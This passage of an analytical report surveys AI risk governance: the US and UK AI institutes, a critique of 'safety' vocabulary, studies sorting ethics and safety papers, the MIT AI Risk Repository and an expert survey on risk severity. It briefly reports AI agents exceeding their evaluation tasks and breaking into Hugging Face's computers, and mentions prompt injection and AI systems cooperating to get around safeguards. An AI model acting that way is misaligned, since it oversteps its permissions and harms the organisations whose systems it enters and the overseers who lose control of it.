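The centre's work has also come closer to the subject of loss of control than its remit suggests. NIST has announced its advice on preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI. The agents at OpenAI and at the British institute both exceeded their tasks during evaluations. The centre is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a user could do without it.

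ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the American centre has stopped publishing its findings on how safely particular AI systems perform, and that Congress began asking why in August. The centre had no permanent director in November, and its budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry, while others think the closer connection might bring the centre more money. In June a House committee advanced a bill to establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

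### The charge of "safety revisionism"

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that the AI industry has taken the word "safety" from engineering and made it meaningless. Both work at the AI Now Institute, and Khlaaf is the former OpenAI engineer who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on poor engineering.

Their argument starts with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis during the Cold War. Starr held that technologists should estimate how likely a system is to hurt people, but that society should decide how much risk to accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed.

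Once society has set a limit, engineers have to show that a system meets it. They write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. Some standards set maximum failure rates. A protective system at the lowest of four "safety integrity levels" may fail up to one in ten times that it is needed, compared with one in 10,000 at the highest.

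Khlaaf and Myers West find that AI companies use this vocabulary without following the method behind it. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses a safety case to set a target, although the target should be set first. Other companies promise that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe", without defining a catastrophe or stating how unlikely it must be. AI companies also use "red-teaming" to mean trying to get harmful answers out of a model, whereas in cybersecurity it means staging an attack to test whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one.

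An official responsible for a weapon or a power grid could see familiar terms and approve a system with only "a veneer of safety". Civilian standards often follow military ones, so weaker standards could spread to hospitals and the police. Khlaaf and Myers West also think the loose usage makes safety easier to dismiss. Power plants are reliable largely because of safety engineering, but US Vice President JD Vance, whom they quote, said that building "reliable power plants" would win the AI future and "hand-wringing about safety" would not.

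The criticism also applies to the British institute because it tests what models can do in general, whereas aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against requirements for its use. DualChem has the same limitation, since nobody has said what score would make a model too dangerous to release.

This criticism is persuasive for a hospital choosing a chatbot, because a high score on general tests would not show that the chatbot keeps records private on that hospital's network. It is less persuasive for misuse, because a safety case covers an approved use and terrorists will not seek approval. Testing a model's capabilities is a reasonable way to look for dangers that no customer has specified. Khlaaf and Myers West also treat harm from autonomous AI systems as speculative, a view that is harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

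The new name resolves one of Khlaaf and Myers West's complaints, since a body called a security institute no longer seems to certify that models are safe. But they warn that putting security ahead of safety will lead to more security failures, because the two depend on each other. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker exploits a flaw in the agent, which obeys any text it reads.

### The case for concentrating on national security

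Kyle mainly argued that the threats are real and growing. He described fraudsters who stole $25 million by using live deepfakes of bank officials on a video call. The institute had found that every model it tested was vulnerable to attempts to bypass its safeguards, and that in 2024 models reached PhD-level performance on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time.

Governments are also well placed to study these threats. The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre and a defence laboratory, which have expertise and secret information that a university or charity would struggle to obtain. Auditing hiring software requires much less of this expertise and information.

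Kyle gave a different reason for leaving out bias. He said the institute's staff are scientists, and that politicians should decide what counts as discrimination. Starr's division of labour supports him on who should decide, but scientists could still measure how often a model rejects qualified applicants from each group and leave ministers to judge the result. They already do something similar with weapons when they measure how much a model helps a novice, which does not settle how much help is too much.

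Lutnick's preference for "demonstrable risks" does not justify leaving out bias either, because researchers can demonstrate discrimination in a hiring model more easily than they can show that AI would enable a biological attack. Bias is left out because of the focus on national security.

A small budget is a better reason to specialise, if someone else covers the other risks. Kyle named programmes in his department that deal with bias, but Lutnick named none in his statement.

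Specialising also does not settle what happens when a system does badly in a test. In the engineering tradition that Khlaaf and Myers West defend, a system is not used without an adequate safety case. But Kyle assured companies that the institute's tests were "not a barrier to market access". *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow.

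## Ethics and safety as research fields: three studies that sort papers

Researchers were already treating bias as a separate subject when the British government left it out of its AI Security Institute's remit. People who study discrimination, privacy and accountability usually call their field AI ethics, while people who study misaligned or uncontrollable systems call theirs AI safety. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought the two names meant much the same until he went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022. That November he told an audience that the two communities "despise each other", as Häggström (2024) recounts.

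Aaronson was partly joking, but three teams have since measured the division by sorting thousands of papers into the two fields. Each team used a different rule, and the choice of rule affects the results.

AI safety began with philosophical work on superintelligence, while AI ethics draws on critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers trace it to inequalities in the society that built the system. In the case of the biased hiring model (example B), a safety researcher might point out that the employer trained it to imitate past managers instead of to find the best applicants. An ethics researcher might ask why those managers rejected people from one group, and who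 decided to automate their judgement.

### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, published between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

They sorted each paper by its keywords. A paper that matched only safety terms, such as "red teaming" or "reward hacking", counted as pure safety, and one that matched only ethics terms, such as "social bias" or "data privacy", counted as pure ethics. The two groups were almost equal, at 45 and 46 per cent of the papers. The other 9.5 per cent matched both lists.

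To study collaboration, Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written one together. *Homophily*, the share of links that join people from the same field, was 83.1 per cent. Of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety authors, 36 join two ethics authors and 17 cross between the fields. If the same authors had chosen partners without regard to field, only about 51 of every 100 links would have joined people from the same field.

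The true gap is probably smaller, because keywords determine each author's field and co-authors share the keywords of their joint papers. Two authors whose only papers are joint ones will always get the same label. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling also breaks the link between co-authorship and labels, so it cannot correct for that link.

The 83.1 per cent figure also does not show that 51 per cent of authors in the network had matched terms from both lists. The published percentages are consistent only if every link joins two authors who each belong to a single field, so the calculation must either omit the links of these mixed authors or assign each of them to a field.

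#### The people who connect the fields

Roytburg and Miller also looked for the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author. The best-connected 1 per cent of authors, about 46 people, appear in 58 per cent of these chains, and the top 5 per cent appear in 88 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a similar figure for the top 5 per cent of papers, but the analysis ranks authors. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the fields is fragile because it depends on so few people.

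This conclusion is weaker than it looks. When the researchers assigned the labels at random, the top 1 per cent of authors still carried 53 per cent of the chains, and the top 5 per cent carried 86 per cent. A few prolific authors would connect almost any two groups in this network, so the concentration is little evidence of anything particular to safety and ethics.

The share of author pairs within five steps of each other is a better sign of separation. For pairs with one author from each field, it is 16.9 per cent, compared with 21.5 per cent under random labels. Safety authors are more closely connected to one another than ethics authors are, with shares of 23.6 per cent for two safety authors and only 15 per cent for two ethics authors. An ethics author is therefore slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author.

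Researchers can read, cite and argue with people they never write with, so co-authorship captures only some of their contact. The sample also leaves out journals and preprints, where much safety research appears.

### Which risks the fields share

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the topics of 3,555 papers, using each paper's source to classify it as ethics or safety. The 1,775 ethics papers are everything published since 2018 at AIES and FAccT, the field's two main conferences. No conference publishes only safety research, so they gathered 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection, 35 laboratories and other organisations, and individual researchers.

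One of the two then read every title and abstract and gave each paper up to three detailed risk categories. The ethics taxonomy has 60 of these, grouped under DeepMind's six areas, and the safety taxonomy has 56. The same person annotated each paper twice, first with its own field's taxonomy and then with both combined. This showed where papers from one field fitted the other's categories, and seven risks stood out as shared by both fields.

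| Shared risk | Typical concern in ethics | Typical concern in safety |
|---|---|---|
| Models that people cannot interpret | People get no usable explanation of a decision | Developers cannot monitor or control the model |
| Wrongly specified systems | People and AI systems misunderstand each other | Designers misjudge what a system does or should do |
| Poor benchmarks | Tests miss unfair outcomes | Tests miss weak performance or dangerous abilities |
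| Weak governance | Nobody is liable for harm | Nobody ensures that systems stay reliable |
| Undisclosed training data | Data include copyrighted or abusive material | Data affect what a model memorises and can do |
| Data that change over time | A fair model becomes unfair | An accurate model becomes inaccurate |
| Malicious use | People give AI systems unethical commands | Attackers bypass safeguards or poison training data |

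The risks that both fields study often involve the same technical problem. Suppose an employer trains a hiring model on applicants from one city and then uses it in another. A safety researcher would test whether the model still picks good candidates, and an ethics researcher would test whether it now rejects qualified people from one group more often. Both would need to know how applicants differ between the two cities.

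Other concerns belong almost entirely to one field. Only ethics papers included much discussion of software that manages workers or of how people can challenge automated decisions, and only safety papers dealt with AI systems that improve themselves or secretly cooperate with one another. The annotator applied "bias in automated decision-making" 843 times, more than any other category in either taxonomy, but the safety taxonomy has no category for social bias.

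Nobody independently repeated this annotation, so another reader might have drawn the boundaries differently.

#### How often papers discuss the other field

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a language model, GPT-6 Luna, read the full papers and score how directly each engages with the other field and how far it combines the two. They found that 95.4 per cent of papers neither engage with the other field nor combine the two to a significant degree. Of the remaining 163, 72 place the two fields' concerns side by side, 59 connect them while discussing their disagreements, and 32 mainly attack the other field. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to do this (1.5 per cent against 0.3).

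The 95 per cent is hard to interpret without a comparison. A paper about a formula for fair lending may have no reason to discuss loss of control, and most papers in any two neighbouring specialties might leave out each other's topics just as often. The scores are also uncertain. The researchers checked 272 papers by hand and at first agreed only moderately with the model, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their own scores where they found those reasons persuasive, so the higher figures are not an independent check.

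The papers that engage with the other field concentrate on human values. About 31 per cent of both the connecting and the attacking papers deal with moral reasoning, compared with 10 per cent of the disengaged ones. A connecting paper might use a safety technique for training models on human preferences to examine whose preferences a model should follow. The attacking papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of these 91 papers is about making models robust against attacks, compared with a fifth of the disengaged papers.

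### Where research on race falls

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, asked what happens to research on racial harm when "safety" is defined the way developers of the most capable models define it. Under that definition, safety research covers misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with CBRN weapons and other catastrophic risks in highly capable systems. Silva and Oduro adopted this narrow definition because it determines when companies have to act under their own safety frameworks.

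Silva and Oduro draw on the theorist Sylvia Wynter, who held that Western thought treats the white bourgeois man as if he stood for all of humanity. They expected AI safety to make a similar mistake by counting some people's suffering as catastrophe and Black people's suffering as bias. They set out which results would contradict this, such as research on race growing alongside safety research at the large machine-learning conferences.

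The study collected 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, and analysed the 69,290 with a usable abstract. The language model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sorted the papers by title and abstract into ethics, safety, reliability and everything else. A second version of the model checked the candidates and confirmed 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. Safety papers grew from 0.5 per cent of all papers in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers, which made up 6 per cent.

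Only eight of the safety papers mention race, six of them just as a dataset attribute, and none names Black communities. Silva and Oduro found 254 papers that focus on race across the two fields. Only three of these describe the racial harm in safety vocabulary.

#### What is true by construction

Silva and Oduro instructed the model to classify papers on social bias in language models as ethics unless a paper studied the bias mainly as a safety problem of the most advanced models. They acknowledge that this makes the finding that race research counts as ethics "partly true by construction". They offer three other measures they consider independent of the labels: how often safety papers mention race, what words papers use for racial harm, and where papers on race appear.

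The count of safety papers that mention race depends more on the sorting rule than Silva and Oduro suggest. If the rule moves most papers on racial bias into ethics, few can remain in safety. The vocabulary measure is better because the model coded it separately from the field, but a paper about racial bias will almost inevitably use the word "bias", which Silva and Oduro list as a typical ethics term.

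Place of publication is the strongest evidence, since it doesn't depend on a classifier. The three ethics conferences published 2.5 per cent of all papers in the sample but 55 per cent of those on race. The four machine-learning conferences published 76 per cent of all papers but only 12 per cent of those on race. Conferences on language technology published the remaining third. Research on race therefore also appears outside ethics conferences, but it is rare at the conferences that publish most safety research.

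The objection does not affect two other findings. First, Silva and Oduro treat evaluations of harm and trustworthiness as one kind of safety paper. Their definition of this kind explicitly includes biased output, yet none of the 91 papers in it treats race as a substantial topic. Second, several papers show that filters for toxic language, or training meant to make models behave well, can harm speakers of African American English. These papers present such side effects of safety methods as ethics problems.

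Silva and Oduro conclude that the line between catastrophe and bias depends on who is harmed, not how severe the harm is. Their data show that the line exists but cannot establish why. A field that studies models more than people would also produce few papers on race, and safety research may be such a field, since only 11 per cent of the safety papers mention harm to any person or social group, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics papers.

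The safety papers rarely deal with the best-known catastrophic risks either. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about biological risk, dangerous capabilities, deception or keeping control of untrustworthy models. Much of that work appears in company reports and preprints, which Silva and Oduro did not include. The study is therefore better evidence about safety research at major conferences than about the whole field.

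### One experiment, three ways of sorting it

Suppose researchers test whether a chatbot gives stereotyped answers about different ethnic groups. How each of the three teams sorting papers would classify this work depends on who did it, where it appeared and how the abstract describes it.

| Version of the paper | Roytburg and Miller (keywords) | Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (source) | Silva and Oduro (main focus) |
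|---|---|---|---|
| A study of "social bias", presented at FAccT | Ethics | Ethics | Ethics |
| The same study by Anthropic, presented at a machine-learning conference | Ethics | Safety, if they judged it relevant | Ethics |
| The same study as a "red teaming" test of advanced models, presented at FAccT | Mixed | Ethics | Safety |

The experiment is the same in all three rows, but one rule classifies it by the words authors choose, another by the institution they belong to, and the third by the problem they want to solve. A researcher who wants funding for safety work has a reason to write "red teaming" in the abstract, and that alone could change the field the paper is assigned to under two of the rules.

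Silva and Oduro compared their labels with Roytburg and Miller's for 4,317 papers that appear in both samples. The labels matched for 81 per cent of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics but only 27 per cent of those they had called safety. Silva and Oduro classified most of the other safety papers as reliability or general machine learning, because Roytburg and Miller's keywords include robustness, which Silva and Oduro mostly count as reliability. The finding that safety overtook ethics in 2025 therefore applies to the narrow definition of safety, and a broader definition could put the date earlier.

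Under Silva and Oduro's rules, privacy papers can also fall in either field. A paper on how to train the hospital chatbot (example A) without exposing patients' records counts as ethics, while one on how an attacker could extract those records counts as safety.

### Should the fields merge?

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) proposes counting any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as AI safety, including work on bias and privacy. This would make much of this sorting unnecessary, since all three papers in the table would belong to one field. Companies would no longer have separate ethics and safety teams, and researchers on both kinds of harm would publish at the same conferences and advise the same politicians.

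Their case rests partly on common causes. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because both were in its training text. Some catastrophes are also larger versions of familiar harms, as when misinformation grows until it undermines democracy. Researchers who study only small harms or only catastrophes may miss what they could learn from the other kind.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also argue that a merged field would reduce harm more effectively, because its members would judge each project on its merits instead of automatically favouring work on catastrophes. Some people fear that catastrophic risks would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would still come first if work on them prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it doesn't.

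This reply only shifts the disagreement to how likely extinction is, because ranking biased hiring against extinction still requires that estimate. The argument also assumes that a merged field would rank projects by the harm they prevent, but the larger or richer group might instead apply its own standards to everyone.

Silva and Oduro worry about this outcome and warn against absorbing research on race into safety "on safety's existing terms". They found that the two fields' standards differ widely. About 38 per cent of safety papers analyse the inside of a model, compared with 2 per cent of ethics papers. About 10 per cent of ethics papers include studies of people, compared with 1 per cent of safety papers. A reviewer used to automated tests might reject a study based on interviews with unsuccessful job applicants, although interviews can reveal harms that no automated test measures.

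The fields use different methods partly because they work on different problems. *There are two factions working to prevent AI dangers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the fields are solving "vastly different problems" and have little in common. This is persuasive for some pairs of problems, such as the biased hiring model and the agents that broke into another company's computers (example C). But the claim is too sweeping for the fields as a whole, since they share seven risks.

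Some of AI ethics would also remain outside a merged field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that questions of power, legitimacy and justice are not mainly about reducing harm. An applicant rejected by an AI model may want to know why, and who gave the model the authority to decide. She could have a right to an answer even if it prevented no future harm.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want the fields to work together on particular problems, and leave open whether the communities or their worldviews should merge. Separate groups can pursue independent lines of research, and some of their disagreements reflect differences in values that a merger would only hide. But separate groups may also reinvent each other's methods or overlook problems that lie between their fields.

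Separation among researchers may also affect policy. Roytburg and Miller criticize international reports on AI safety for largely neglecting bias. Their criticism fits the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* but not the first, which had an entry on bias.

Ethics and safety researchers have the strongest reason to work together where one field's remedy causes the other's problem. Toxicity filters that penalise a dialect are one example. Another is the conflict between privacy and robustness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a mathematical proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. A privacy specialist and a robustness specialist could each meet their own target and still find that no model meets both.

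Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks that would detect such conflicts. For example, a single test could measure whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. A developer who strengthened a filter against weapons instructions would then see whether the model had also started refusing harmless questions written in African American English. Researchers could build the test without agreeing on which harm matters more, but the developer would still have to decide how many wrongful refusals to accept for each dangerous answer blocked.

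## Merging and rating the categories: the MIT repository and its expert survey

Ethics and safety researchers often give the same risk different names, and so do governments and companies. The AI Risk Repository, a public database run by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland, combines the categories from 74 existing schemes. Slattery and colleagues built it and sorted the risks twice, by cause and by subject. Members of the same team then asked 272 experts how much harm each kind of risk was likely to do.

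### One name for several risks, several names for one

Slattery and colleagues find that writing about AI risks contains what psychologists call "jingle" fallacies, in which people treat two things as the same because they share a name, and "jangle" fallacies, in which people treat one thing as two because it has two names. Their example of a shared name is "privacy", but "loss of control" is at least as confusing, since it can mean a leaked file, the spread of weapons knowledge or an AI system that nobody can shut down.

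The opposite problem arises with "misalignment", "rogue AI" and "uncontrollable AI", which often refer to much the same danger. A government counting headings could take them for three risks, and an auditor searching for one name would miss documents that used the others. To avoid both mistakes, someone has to compare the descriptions instead of the names.

### How the team gathered 74 schemes

Slattery and colleagues began searching Scopus, a database of academic publications, and seven preprint servers on 4 April 2024. They looked for documents that combined a term for AI, a word such as "framework" or "taxonomy", and one of "risk", "harm" or "hazard". They also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions. They found 17,288 documents in total.

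Two researchers screened the titles and abstracts with ASReview, a program that learns from its users' decisions and shows them the most promising documents next. They stopped after 7,945 documents, when 50 in a row had proved irrelevant and other conditions had been met, leaving 9,343 unscreened. Stopping early saves a lot of time but can miss relevant work. The team already considered four papers essential, and the program's first model ranked one of them several thousand places down the list. A second model found it within two documents.

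The team assessed 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025 people had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 74. Experts had also suggested nine of the original 43, so more than half of the 74 came from recommendations. The collection therefore depends partly on what the team's contacts knew about.

Slattery and colleagues included only documents that proposed a broad classification scheme of their own. They excluded schemes limited to one industry, one place or one kind of risk, such as a classification of unfair decisions.

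They then copied every category and subcategory of risk in its original wording, which gave 1,725 entries. The number of different dangers is much smaller. A scheme that lists "privacy risks" and, under that heading, the leaking of personal data contributes two entries, and many other schemes contain similar ones.

### Sorting by cause

Slattery and colleagues built both taxonomies using a method called best-fit framework synthesis. For each, they chose an existing scheme, tried to sort the entries with it, and looked at what did not fit. They then revised the scheme and tried again until all the relevant entries fit.

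The MIT repository's classification of causes began with Roman Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy, which groups dangerous AI systems by when they become dangerous and whether the danger comes from people, the environment or the system itself. Three rounds of revision produced three variables: entity (a human or an AI system), intent (an expected or unexpected outcome) and timing (before or after deployment). Deployment begins when end users, not just developers, use the product.

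Each variable also has the value "other" for mixed or unclear cases, so there are 27 possible combinations. Four of them are especially relevant to the categories in other schemes:

| Entity | Intent | Timing | Share of coded entries | Closest familiar category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Intentional | After deployment | 18% | Misuse |
| AI | Unintentional | After deployment | 14% | Malfunction |
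| AI | Intentional | After deployment | 5% | Loss of control |
| AI | Intentional | Before deployment | Under 2% | Loss of control during development |

The hospital chatbot that reveals a patient's record (example A) belongs in the second row. The AI agents that broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test (example C) belong in the last row if the developer had not yet released the model. Slattery and colleagues warn that too much attention to risks after deployment may lead people to overlook threats from development, and the break-in is a good reason to take that warning seriously.

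The classification of the biased hiring model (example B) depends on how a scheme describes it, because the coders followed the original wording and did not try to work out the real cause. They would code the entity as AI if the scheme stated that "AI systems discriminate", and as human if it attributed the bias to developers choosing poor training data.

This makes the overall totals hard to use. Authors attributed 42 per cent of the coded risks to AI systems and 38 per cent to humans, and Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the first group with technical standards and the second with training requirements. But an author could move the risk of biased hiring from one group to the other by rewording one sentence, without changing the best remedy.

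### Where security, ethical and loss-of-control risks fall

To sort risks by subject, the team began with DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy. It had no suitable place for failures of AI systems, attacks on them, or competition between developers, so the team added categories for these. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

| Domain | Subdomains | Schemes that include it | Share of all entries |
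|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 3 | 70% | 14% |
| Privacy and security | 2 | 67% | 13% |
| Misinformation | 2 | 47% | 5% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 3 | 73% | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | 2 | 52% | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 6 | 77% | 19% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 6 | 78% | 26% |

The MIT repository divides security risks between two domains. Attacks on AI systems fall under "privacy and security", while weapons, cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud fall under "malicious actors and misuse". No heading is specific to threats against the state, so an AI-assisted attack on a country's power grid and a scam that empties one person's bank account both fall under "malicious actors and misuse", in different subdomains.

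Ethical risks are more scattered. Discrimination is in the first domain, privacy in the second, and the unfair distribution of AI's benefits in the sixth.

Loss of control appears in at least three subdomains. The sudden kind mostly falls under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", often called misalignment, in the last domain. The abilities an AI system would need to escape have their own subdomain, "AI possessing dangerous capabilities". The gradual kind falls under "loss of human agency and autonomy", in the domain of human-computer interaction. That subdomain also covers a person who lets a chatbot choose their meals, so it groups a private habit with the disempowerment of a whole society.

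Example A clearly belongs under privacy and example B under discrimination. Example C could go under misalignment or dangerous capabilities. If the agents worked together, as those at Hugging Face did, it also fits "multi-agent risks", which include AI systems cooperating to get around safeguards.

### How much each scheme covers

The average scheme covers 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest cover one, and the broadest covers 20. Several of the schemes that Slattery and colleagues coded are already familiar:

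| Scheme | Subdomains covered |
|---|---|
| Uuk and colleagues' systemic risks | 18 |
| TC260's Framework 1.0 | 15 |
| DeepMind's taxonomy | 13 |
| International AI Safety Report, January 2025 | 11 |
| Shelby and colleagues' sociotechnical harms | 10 |
| Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's catastrophic risks | 6 |
| Chin's catastrophic risks | 5 |
| Critch and Russell's decision tree | 4 |

A scheme that covers few subdomains is not necessarily flawed. Critch and Russell wanted to trace who is responsible for harm to whole societies, and a separate entry for offensive language would not have helped them. The table is more useful for finding gaps in schemes that aim to be broad. TC260's framework covers nearly twice as many subdomains as the average scheme, but the nine it misses include the concentration of power and failures of governance. This fits the earlier finding that its list of risks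 omits governments as a possible source of harm to their own citizens.

### Risks that most schemes leave out

Only two schemes, or 3 per cent, include AI welfare, the possibility that AI systems could become sentient and people might mistreat them. Five schemes, or 7 per cent, include multi-agent risks, which can arise even when each AI system behaves acceptably by itself. In one experiment, one driving model was trained on American customs for letting emergency vehicles pass and another on Indian customs. Together they blocked traffic in 77.5 per cent of scenarios, although both sets of customs are meant to clear the way.

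Such risks are "unconventional" in the sense that few lists include them. An insurer would consider an AI takeover unconventional in another sense, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a premium. Misalignment is unconventional only in the insurer's sense, since 49 per cent of schemes include it but no AI system has permanently escaped human control.

The risk that AI systems work less well for some groups is well documented, but only 16 per cent of schemes list it. The figure is low partly because of how entries were counted. The coders put each entry in the single most relevant subdomain, so a general entry on "bias" probably went under unfair discrimination, which 63 per cent of schemes include.

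Few schemes include multi-agent risks, probably because these risks are new. Most of the schemes were written about single models that answer questions, before agents were common. Leaving multi-agent risks out has been harder to justify since July 2026, when about 1,200 agents exchanged messages at OpenAI. Only two schemes mention AI welfare, but this is weaker evidence of neglect, because Slattery and colleagues excluded papers about a single kind of risk and so would have missed any specialised work on the subject.

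### How reliable the sorting is

Slattery and colleagues considered only documents in English. The collection contains only one of the official Chinese schemes described earlier, TC260's Framework 1.0. A risk that Chinese or French authors often discuss could therefore look rare.

One person coded each entry and discussed difficult ones with the team. Having a second person code every entry independently would have shown how often trained coders disagree. The team has not tested whether outsiders would sort new risks in the same way. Differences in coding matter most for the small categories. If a second coder had moved two schemes out of multi-agent risks, that category's share would have fallen from 7 to 4 per cent, whereas the same change would hardly affect the share for unfair discrimination.

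The repository also does not record how likely or severe each risk is. A company could use the 24 subdomains as a checklist, but would not know which to address first.

### Asking 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) tried to fill this gap with a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and sharing reasons can clear up disagreements caused by misreading a definition.

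The 272 experts came from 37 countries, though 79 per cent of those who gave a region were in North America or Europe. Each had worked on AI risk for at least two years or made at least three substantial research contributions. The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025, and 214 people completed all three.

Each expert rated only the subdomains they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, to September 2030. The levels cover ten kinds of harm, including these four:

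| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most a contained breach of basic data |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Up to 1,000 people identifiable |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Up to 1 million people identifiable |
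| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression | Over 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state |

The leaked patient record in example A would count as minor or even negligible. The hiring model would count as minor if one employer used it and substantial if its use were widespread.

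Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion. They raised it to $100 billion after a trial with six experts, because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. This left a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic", where Apollo Research's "CyberChain Reaction" scenario, with a cost of $50 billion, would fall.

Different kinds of harm are also hard to equate. Placing a million deaths at the same level as a loss of $100 billion implies that one death is as bad as losing $100,000, far less than governments usually assume when deciding whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues accept that the levels may not match, and note that a lasting authoritarian regime might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million.

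The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The descriptions were deliberately short, so one expert may have imagined voluntary tests while another imagined licences for developers.

### The highest ratings

These five risks had the highest average severity under business as usual.

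| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

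Two ratings can have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. Suppose one expert splits the points equally between "substantial" and "severe". The average is 3.5, with no chance of catastrophe. If another expert gives 5 points to "negligible", 10 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 30 to "severe" and 20 to "catastrophic", the average is also 3.5, but the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. False information can therefore come close to dangerous capabilities in average severity while having a much smaller chance of catastrophe.

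The order of the five is not reliable, because their average severities differ by only 0.05 and their intervals for catastrophe overlap. The intervals describe only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They do not account for the possibility that the experts as a group are wrong.

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe under business as usual. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. The last three are not among the four risks that the EU's Code requires every developer of a model with systemic risk to assess. However, only 34 experts claimed knowledge of environmental harm, and people who specialise in a danger may be more worried about it than others.

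A separate question avoided this problem by showing every expert all 24 risks and asking for the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked first, but only 26.8 per cent chose them. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth on this list but twentieth by severity, so the two ways of asking can give quite different priorities.

### Misalignment, discrimination and privacy

The estimated chance of a catastrophe from misalignment was 9 per cent with mitigations, eight points below the implied figure of about 17 per cent under business as usual. With mitigations, discrimination and loss of privacy must each lie between 5 and 10 per cent, since every risk kept at least a 5 per cent chance and neither was among the five that stayed above 10. Misalignment is therefore at most about four points ahead of either with mitigations.

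The small difference is surprising, because many people would call misalignment potentially catastrophic and discrimination merely unfair. One reason for it is that the survey let experts add up losses over time. An expert on discrimination argued that pragmatic measures could hardly keep the cost of biased AI decisions below $20 billion a year. Over five years, that would come to $100 billion, the threshold for a catastrophe. The same losses would not count under California's SB 53, which requires the harm to come from a single incident.

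Another reason is that different people rated the three risks. About 125 experts said they knew about misalignment, 100 about discrimination and 106 about privacy. If each group was especially worried about its own subject, as Saeri and colleagues think possible, that would bring the ratings closer together. The comparison would be more convincing if everyone had rated all three.

The experts also disagreed sharply about misalignment, which the average rating doesn't show. Some thought that AI systems have no real goals and that the danger comes from the human values they absorb. Another expected that by 2030 models would complete tasks that take a software engineer 40 to 80 hours, which would allow a misaligned agent to mount a long cyberattack on critical infrastructure. All of them answered before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a new survey might produce higher ratings.

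### Two categories for the same weapon

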